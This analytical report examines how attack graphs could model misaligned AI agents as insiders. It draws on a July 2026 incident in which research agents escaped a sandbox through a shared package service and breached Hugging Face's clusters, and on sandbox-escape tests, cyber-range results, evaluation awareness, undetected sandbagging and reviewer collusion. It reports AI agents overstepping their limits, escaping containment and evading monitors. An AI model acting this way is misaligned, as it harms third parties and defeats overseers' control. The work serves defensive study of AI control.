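No organisation had the data to map the whole route. OpenAI could have mapped its research network from the sandbox outward, and Hugging Face could have mapped its production systems from an ordinary user account inward. The application on Modal belonged to neither company. The table shows what each company could have mapped on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its evaluations.

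| Step | What made it possible | Could a graph have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to package service | A permitted connection | Yes |
| One agent to another | A service that many agents could write to | Yes, if the analyst counted shared storage as a connection |
| Package service to internet | The service's own connection and a flaw in its software | The connection, yes; the flaw, only as an assumption |
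| Internet to Hugging Face user account | Credentials exposed in public | Only by assuming that a user's credential would leak, or by searching for leaks |
| User account to production worker | Unknown flaws in the processing of uploads | The flow of data, yes; the flaws, only as an assumption |
| Worker to several clusters | Broad rights and long-lived credentials | Mostly yes |

An identity graph would have helped Hugging Face most with the step from one worker to several clusters. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's judgment that the weaknesses were familiar, such as overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid too long, and that a capable person could have exploited them too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new.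 Hugging Face could have used the graph to find and remove the route without expecting an AI agent or knowing how an intruder would get into the first worker. Neither company has published the full permissions, though, so outsiders can't confirm that every link would have been visible in the graph.

The package service was a harder case because a program such as MulVAL, which works from a list of known flaws, might have found no route from the sandbox to the internet on 7 July. OpenAI had just blocked the flaws it knew about. A more cautious analyst would have assumed that agents could take over any service they could contact, and the graph would then have shown a route from the sandbox to the internet. This assumption resembles Lippmann and Ingols's advice to leave out the details of individual attacks.

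OpenAI had good reason for that assumption. Agents had reached the internet through the service in May and gained administrator rights over it in June. In early July the company removed a credential that many agents shared and blocked the vulnerable routes, but agents could still contact the service and the service could still contact the internet. Agents got through again on 8 July, because blocking known flaws in the service left other flaws that led across the same boundary. Removing either connection would have cut this route, whatever flaws the agents found.

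An analyst would have had difficulty choosing a target beforehand. One worried about cheating would probably have picked the scoring program or the test answers, not another company's clusters. The agents went to Hugging Face because they guessed that it might hold useful material. OpenAI could have avoided having to choose a target by computing everything an agent could reach from the sandbox. That list would have included the public internet, which would have been alarming enough on its own.

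A list of reachable systems would not have shown how fast or large the attack would be. Hugging Face says that most of the 17,600 actions led nowhere and that the agents kept returning to earlier leads until they found a combination that worked. The successful steps were hard to pick out among the failures. With a graph drawn beforehand, the defenders could have identified the few connections to watch closely, but they would still have needed to respond within hours, on a weekend.

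### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that denying agents direct internet access was not enough, because the agents could exploit shared services that had access, which gave them transitive paths to the internet. The company now prohibits both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk work and enforces this with technical controls. Such work may use only a service that provides stored copies of internet content, and only when a specific task needs it. OpenAI has also removed the package service from the environment where the agents ran.

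Two separate layers are meant to isolate high-risk work from the network, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster that hosts it. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. According to SecurityWeek, the aim is that compromising one workload should not be enough to gain access to the internet or internal networks.

Two layers that share an unknown flaw count as only one obstacle, as in the k-zero-day measure. They could also fail together if the same administrator account controlled both. OpenAI says that its controls should be independent but doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they are. The events of 19 July raise this question because the secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which might have let them interfere with the system that was supposed to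 catch them.

Monitors that read the models' reasoning now notify OpenAI staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

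The new boundaries could weaken as staff add services and change permissions. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly to check whether the isolation still holds.

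## Attack graphs and the testing of AI agents

When OpenAI has its own models attack its research environment, it learns whether the isolation holds. It doesn't learn whether those models would have attacked if nobody had asked them to. Tests of AI agents can address three separate questions:

- Can the model complete a path to the target?
- Would it try?
- Would the safeguards stop it?

Ability, inclination and safeguards roughly match the means, motive and opportunity that METR used to sort its evidence. An attack graph helps assess ability and safeguards, but not inclination.

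Older attack graphs mixed the questions together. Wang and colleagues defined the probability of a step as the share of attackers who can and will take it, which makes sense for a crowd of unknown intruders. A company that runs one known model can measure the parts separately:

P(harm) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries and nobody interferes) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries and could otherwise succeed).

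A low value for any one of these keeps the risk low. But multiplying published figures would be a mistake, because they come from different models, tasks and networks.

### What a graph could specify

A test of an agent's ability needs a starting position and a target, as a reachability calculation does, and cyber ranges already have both. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises simulated company networks with defined boundaries and known completion paths, based on attacks that SpecterOps staff have carried out for clients. A customer can test a model on a whole path or on one obstacle, or order a scenario built around a particular attack path. Of the published practices, this comes closest to deriving a test from an attack graph.

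Such a range represents a typical company. A test of an agent in its actual job would have to start from that agent's own account and permissions. Delaney and colleagues similarly asked developers to test their defences with a model that has its everyday access. No published test appears to use a starting position taken from an attack graph of a real company.

Testers also need to know that a test's boundaries exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this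 search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A reachability calculation from the test machine could have revealed the open route before the evaluations began, if it had used the real connections rather than the intended ones. Nobody appears to have published such a check based on an attack graph.

A graph could also record which paths the tests have covered. In the S-M-K-T example, a model might gain control of the file server (step a) and take the payroll records directly (step b). The testers would then not know whether it could also obtain the key (step d) and open the encrypted backup (step c). If the company fixed b and declared the records safe, it would be assuming that the model could not use this second route, which nobody had tested. No published work appears to measure coverage this way, though Gekker and colleagues want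 common standards for attacking AI systems in tests and ranked them second among the most cost-effective projects.

### Ability: the AISI cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can complete long attacks on simulated networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. Testers can score a model by the number of steps it completes or by the share of attempts in which it reaches the end. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6.

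A small improvement at each step can produce a jump of this size. If all 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, p, an attempt would reach the end with probability p³². A 30% completion rate corresponds to p = 0.963, and a 60% rate to p = 0.984. Real steps differ in difficulty, agents can retry them, and luck can affect the results of only ten attempts. Even so, the calculation shows why a model that does only slightly better on single tasks can be much better at complete attacks.

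Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models. On single tasks in simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so these tasks no longer separate the models much. GPT-6 Astra also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

#### Zero Energy

Earlier AISI ranges had a weak path built in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no such path. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

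The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate domains for office work, administration and research. The models started on one machine with network access but no credentials for these domains. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and gave them no further guidance.

| Range | Planted route? | Model | Attempts that reached the target |
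|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so this result doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

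GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These runs cost much less than the wages of a team of specialists.

The models went beyond repeating known attacks. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. An attack graph based only on known techniques would have left out any new ones they devised. An administrator could allow for this with k-zero-day safety, which counts the unknown flaws an attacker would need, but the same count offers less protection if a model can do original security research for $168.

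#### How far the result carries over

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours, so a staffed security team would have had most of a day to notice the intruder. Irregular's tests suggest that detection might still work, because GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%).

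AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten accounts and old software that build up in real companies. These differences don't all make the test easier, because forgotten accounts often give attackers extra routes and cloud services would have required different skills.

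A router error gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first gaining control of the outer machines, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have crossed the outer boundary. This limitation matters a great deal for predicting attacks from the internet but much less for a misaligned agent, which starts inside the company and usually has a valid credential. In that respect, Zero Energy gave the models a harder starting position than a real agent would have.

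A model's failure on the range is not good evidence that it is safe to deploy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet some of the agents in the July 2026 intrusion ran on it, though many more ran on another model.

### Inclination: the Siren test

The models in Zero Energy attacked because AISI told them to. To find out what a model does without that instruction, testers have to give it ordinary work and an opportunity to exceed its permissions.

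*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether a model will leave its sandbox. The model gets a routine software task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox, such as a credential, a file or a simulated internet service, would help with the task, but the task never gives the model permission to leave. Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all of which run inside a stronger outer sandbox so that nothing real is at risk.

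Anthropic measures whether a model reaches outside its sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use is "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

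A separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios measured how often models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Both tests show a large improvement, though Anthropic hasn't fully established what caused it. Neither measures the rate in everyday work, since the testers chose tempting scenarios and ran the models without the safeguards of released products. If a company ran 1,000 agents under such conditions, a 3.1% rate would mean about 31 cases.

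When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and stated its rules in the instructions, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing instructions that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. This is consistent with agents overstepping because they are trying hard to finish a task.

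These results are a reason not to give an arrow in an attack graph a single probability that an agent would try that step. The same model could try the same path often under one set of instructions and rarely under another.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic checked for this in a separate audit of its models' behaviour, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that suspicion of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

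The same test result could come from a fairly reliable model or a dangerous one, depending on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of all test runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 5.4% of the others (3.1 ÷ 0.57). If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, it misbehaves in 62% of the others.

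A model that suspects nothing is real may also behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

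In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

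Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Testers can't settle this by running more scenarios of the same kind, because a model that recognises one may recognise the others too.

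### Safeguards: containment tests and safety cases

Uncertainty about whether an agent would try to misbehave makes it more important to limit what it could do if it tried. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as models gain abilities and access. An attack graph can help estimate that damage by showing everything reachable from the agent's account.

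Anthropic found that users who had to approve each of an agent's actions approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. An attack graph that showed human approval as a solid barrier would therefore overstate the protection.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models in training have no live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order, which took longer in July. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

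OpenAI's strongest models continually attack the containment to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's earlier article *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that in such tests, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate the programs inside them), found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training.

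A successful escape proves that a path exists, whatever the model's motives, but a failed attempt proves much less because the model may have lacked the skill, started from the wrong place or not tried. The last possibility is realistic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security restrictions, so the result is evidence that it could hide its ability, but not that it usually does.

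OpenAI wants to combine such evidence into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines that cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can appear at each stage of development, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in older industries.

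Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already uses a similar form, dividing its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. An overlooked path inside the company would weaken that claim, however well the models did in tests. The report also lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

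Outsiders have begun to check some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment from the inside. Assessors with that access could compare an attack graph with the real permissions, which the public can't do. No published safety case for an AI agent appears to include an attack graph.

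## Which assumptions fail when the attacker is the deployed system

A safety case that relied on an attack graph would need an argument that the graph describes the right attacker. Nobody appears to have published such an argument for AI agents, but one can reconstruct it from the definitions and stated assumptions of existing methods. It has seven premises:

1. The attack has a point of entry, where defenders can try to stop it.
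2. To do harm, the attacker must take at least one step it has no permission to take.
3. The network's code and settings don't depend on the attacker.
4. The analyst knows every kind of step the attacker could take.
5. There is one attacker, who starts in one place.
6. The defences are separate from the attacker.
7. The analyst knows what the attacker wants.

If all seven assumptions are true and the graph contains no path to the target, the target is safe from this attacker. A misaligned agent casts doubt on all of them. But some are only conventions of the field and aren't needed for the mathematics, so an analyst can drop them and keep the method.

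### 1. The attack has a point of entry

An AI agent has an account before it does anything wrong, so its attack doesn't include a step to gain initial access. A company that monitors only its outer boundary will not see the attack.

The definition of an attack graph doesn't require a break-in. The analyst can choose any initial states for a state graph. *URSID* (2023) describes attack scenarios as graphs in which each node is a session under one user's identity on one machine. The starting position is usually the attacker's own computer, but for an insider threat it can be a machine inside the network. For an AI agent, the analyst would start from its service account on the machine it runs on.

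A harder problem is that nobody may know everything the agent starts with. Its rights may change from task to task, and it may inherit access from earlier agents, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Monotonicity helps here, because extra rights can only add to what an attacker can reach. Let reach(X) be everything an attacker who starts with X can obtain. Then

X ⊆ Y ⇒ reach(X) ⊆ reach(Y).

An analyst can therefore start from all the rights the agent might hold on any task. The analysis will find everything the agent could reach on each task, plus some false alarms that depend on two rights it never holds at the same time. It will still miss any right that nobody listed, so the company also has to search for forgotten credentials. With accurate data, existing methods fully answer this objection.

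### 2. Harm requires a forbidden step

An agent that releases software can do serious harm with the access its job requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of people doing so by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a faulty code release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

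Google DeepMind argued in the safety case under review that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues reply that neither accident involved stealth. Both depended on access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls. Accidents show how much damage one accepted change can cause, though not how likely an AI agent is to make such a change.

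Human insiders pose the same problem. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* distinguishes breaches of a company's security rules from harm an AI does while obeying them. Harm done within the rules usually takes many bad actions instead of a few.

An attack graph can include permitted steps, such as the ordinary login in Jha and colleagues' example. An analyst could make "a faulty update is running on customers' machines" the target and draw editing, merging and releasing the code as the steps that lead to it. If one agent is allowed to take all three steps, the graph shows that it can reach the target without breaking any rule, and where a second approval would interrupt the path.

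A harmful update takes the same path through the graph as a good one, so the graph can't distinguish them, and removing a step would stop the company's releases. *The Danger Within* (2024) proposes modelling insider threats with diagrams of a company's business processes, which graphs of insider attacks leave out. Such a diagram could show which of an agent's tasks nobody checks, but not whether the agent did them well.

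Gradual harm is even harder to represent. In February 2026, Anthropic listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm. The first was "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which the model holds back effort across a wide range of work. Each piece of work is permitted, and no single one takes the company from a safe state to an unsafe one, so a reachability calculation has no target state. The objection can therefore be met in part with attack graphs when one action does the damage, but not when the damage comes from the poor quality of many pieces of work.

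### 3. The network doesn't depend on the attacker

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume a fixed network. Their method can account for a flaw repaired during the analysis by setting its probability to zero, but a new machine or a newly discovered flaw requires a new graph.

AI agents change networks as part of their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. An agent that writes code and settings partly determines the attack graph that is supposed to show what it can reach.

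The simplest response is to recompute the attack graph after every change. MulVAL is fast enough that the computation is not a major obstacle, but the company must also collect the new data and act on the result before an attacker can exploit the change.

An analyst can also allow for changes in advance. A server that runs an agent's code gives the agent rights, much as Dacier and Deswarte's novice gave an expert rights by running the expert's configuration file. This suggests that the graph should have an arrow from the agent to the account that runs its code, unless someone independent has to approve the code first. Likewise, an agent that can edit a firewall's rules should be treated as having every connection the firewall could permit. These arrows may exaggerate the danger, but with them the analyst doesn't have to model every possible sequence of changes, a problem that Harrison and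 colleagues proved no general algorithm can solve.

Some agents can also edit their own stored memory or configuration. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that several industry threat catalogues now include corrupted memory. These files need protection like any others, but the agent also reads them when deciding what to do next. An attack graph can record who may write to them, but it can't predict how the agent will behave after reading them.

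Changes can also outlast the agent that made them. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which one model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The earlier model may do this deliberately, or the weakness may arise because staff come to rely on that model too much. Recomputing the attack graph would reveal an extra permission or connection but would miss a fault in the code that no scanner recognises, so existing methods handle changes to settings well but changes to code only partly.

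### 4. The analyst knows the possible steps

Programs that build attack graphs can't invent a new kind of step, but AI models sometimes can, as the Zero Energy results suggest.

Researchers have modelled this gap in the defender's knowledge mathematically. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator of attack and defence, defines A as the set of all actions open to the attacker and D ⊆ A as the set the defender knows about. An action in A but not in D is a zero-day attack, and it joins D once the attacker has used it and the defender has discovered and analysed it. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) treats an unknown flaw as an extra arrow that only the attacker can see. In its example, a tree of seven machines, two such arrows gave the attacker more paths to every target.

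The defender can't tell from this notation where the missing arrow is. Seven machines allow 7 × 6 = 42 arrows, of which a tree uses six, so one unknown flaw could be in any of 36 places. A network of 1,000 machines has almost a million possible places. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) simulated defenders who could inspect only part of an attack graph, for example 75% of its nodes, against an attacker who could use all of it. The defences performed worse than with full knowledge, though the work doesn't report by how much.

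An analyst can avoid guessing by assuming, as in the July case, that the agent can take over every service it can contact. Many networks will then look indefensible. The k-zero-day measure is less drastic, but it is also less reassuring when the attacker is good at finding flaws.

Probabilities estimated at the start of an attack could also be out of date before the end if the attacker gets better along the way. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't, but the models in Zero Energy built their own tools as they went.

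A company can sometimes prove that a step is impossible. Gekker and colleagues recommend more use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. They suggest proving, for instance, that an agent can't send more than a fixed amount of data to outside networks. An analyst could then omit an arrow from the attack graph because the step is impossible, not just because nobody has found a flaw that allows it. Such proofs have been too laborious for most systems, though Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents may make them easier.

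The objection has only a partial answer, because assumed flaws and proofs both require the analyst to know that a component or connection exists. They would not have helped an analyst who did not realise that OpenAI's package service could carry messages between agents.

### 5. There is one attacker in one place

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent. Gekker and colleagues point out that the copies can coordinate and explore many routes in parallel without tiring, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

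Checking each agent's access separately can miss what several agents could do together. Suppose the company in the S-M-K-T example has removed the direct route to the payroll records (step b). The remaining route, opening the encrypted backup (step c), requires both the key (K) and control of the file server (M). One agent maintains the file server and another manages the keys.

| Starting position | Facts reachable | Payroll records reached? |
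|---|---|---|
| First agent: {M} | {M} | No |
| Second agent: {K} | {K} | No |
| Both agents: {M, K} | {M, K, T} | Yes |

A program can find the joint route in a single run if the analyst enters both positions in the same initial state. The initial states in a state graph are usually alternatives, and the attacker begins in only one of them, so cooperating agents need one state that includes all their positions. Combining the positions makes no difference in an identity graph, because each step there has only one requirement, which one of the agents must be able to meet alone.

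Combining every agent in the company would often be too pessimistic, since many cannot communicate with each other. Gekker and colleagues suggest that operators write rules such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C" and verify that the system enforces them. An analyst could then combine only the agents that can exchange information. The grouping has to reflect the actual connections rather than the intended ones, because OpenAI had also intended to keep its agents apart.

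An attack graph with several starting positions can show what a group of agents can reach, but not how likely the group is to succeed. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of completing a path, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents are copies of one model and all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 0.1%. The true figure could be anywhere between these, and it could rise during the attack as agents learn from one another.

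### 6. The defences are separate from the attacker

Many attack graphs would show code review as an obstacle, because the attacker needs someone else's approval. But the reviewer may be another copy of the model that wrote the code. It might be too lenient or miss the same faults the author missed.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge their own actions more leniently. Each model judged an action either in a fresh session or in the conversation where the action had just taken place. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that it was their own. In one coding test, a model's ratings ranked a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh session, but only 89% of the time when the model wrote and rated the change in the same reply. In another setting, models were five times as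 likely to approve code that followed planted malicious instructions.

A company can remedy this bias by starting a new session for the review, even with the same model, because telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to make it lenient. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on prepared examples, where the bias is weak or absent, and so may overestimate how well a monitor will work on its own output.

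#### Shared mistakes

A new session doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend has continued, a better reviewer could be less independent of a capable author.

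*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas among people it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. To see what this means, suppose three forecasters make errors of equal average size, centred on zero, with correlation r between each pair. The average of their forecasts then has a mean squared error of

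(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

times that of one forecaster. With r = 0.77 this is 85%, so the second and third models add little. With r = 0.2, a typical value for people, it is 47%. Forecasting is a different task from reviewing code, though, and a reviewer can sometimes run the code to check it.

In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked AI models to review 89 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven security flaws, giving each piece to the model that had written it. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable, so a model can find many of its own mistakes when asked to look. The figure doesn't show how often the models would also have flagged sound code.

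In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller Gemini model did no better than Claude. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because nobody could confirm that the records were unedited, and the remaining Claude records lack the original output.

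*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite results when Claude and Codex each reviewed their own code, and found that reviewers sometimes broke correct code. An analyst therefore can't assign the same strength to a second review for every pair of models.

#### Independent specifications

Reviewers may miss bugs partly because they don't know what the code is meant to do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five familiar kinds of bug in every run, but on functions that required specialist knowledge, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, Claude raised an irrelevant concern, missed the actual error and declared the code correct in all five reviews. Without a written specification, the detection rate for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%. A test that someone else derived from the specification can catch such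 errors even if every model shares a blind spot.

#### Representing a dependent reviewer

Bayesian attack graphs can represent shared mistakes by giving both reviewers' decisions a common cause. If each reviewer misses 21% of flaws independently, the two together miss about 4.4%. If they always miss the same flaws, they still miss 21%. The analyst needs to know where a particular pair falls between these figures, which nobody has measured for most pairs.

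These studies measure reviewers' mistakes and leniency, but they do not test a reviewer that wants a harmful change to pass. Khullar and colleagues distinguish the bias they found from deliberate collusion, though both could lead to the same approval. A cautious way to model collusion is to include the reviewer's rights in the attacker's starting position. Approval by another copy of the agent then offers no protection in the graph, but approval by a person still does. Barrett and colleagues warn that people are also imperfect reviewers, because AI systems may produce more work than staff can check and staff may come to trust it too readily.

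The same problem affects any model that gathers data for the graph or investigates an attack, as METR and Redwood's investigators recognised in the July case. Existing methods can address this problem in a worst-case analysis by treating every similar model as hostile, but can only partly address it in a realistic estimate of risk.

### 7. The analyst knows the attacker's goal

The analyst must choose which target a cut protects and which states count as success in a standard state graph. With a misaligned agent, the analyst may choose the wrong target or success states, as could easily have happened before the July incident.

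One response is to list many possible goals. Phuong and colleagues list hypothetical threats from internal AI and make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker pursues all of them. Anthropic's eight pathways could serve a similar purpose, though some fit a graph better than others. For a model running undetected inside the company, an analyst could use the machines and rights it would need as targets. For poisoned training data, the graph could show which accounts can change the data. But the pathways also include sabotage of decisions within major governments, which are not machines, accounts or files on the company's network.

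The analyst can also leave out the goal and list everything the agent can reach. This list stays the same even if the agent's goal changes, but it may be very long. Staff still have to decide what to protect first, and they may overlook something that seems worthless to them but is useful to an agent.

Not knowing the attacker's goal makes estimates of likelihood less reliable than estimates of reach, because whether an attacker tries a step depends on what it wants. An agent that is only trying to finish its work may ignore a route for months, then take it when a task makes it useful. Existing methods can calculate what such an agent could reach, but not the probability that it will try.
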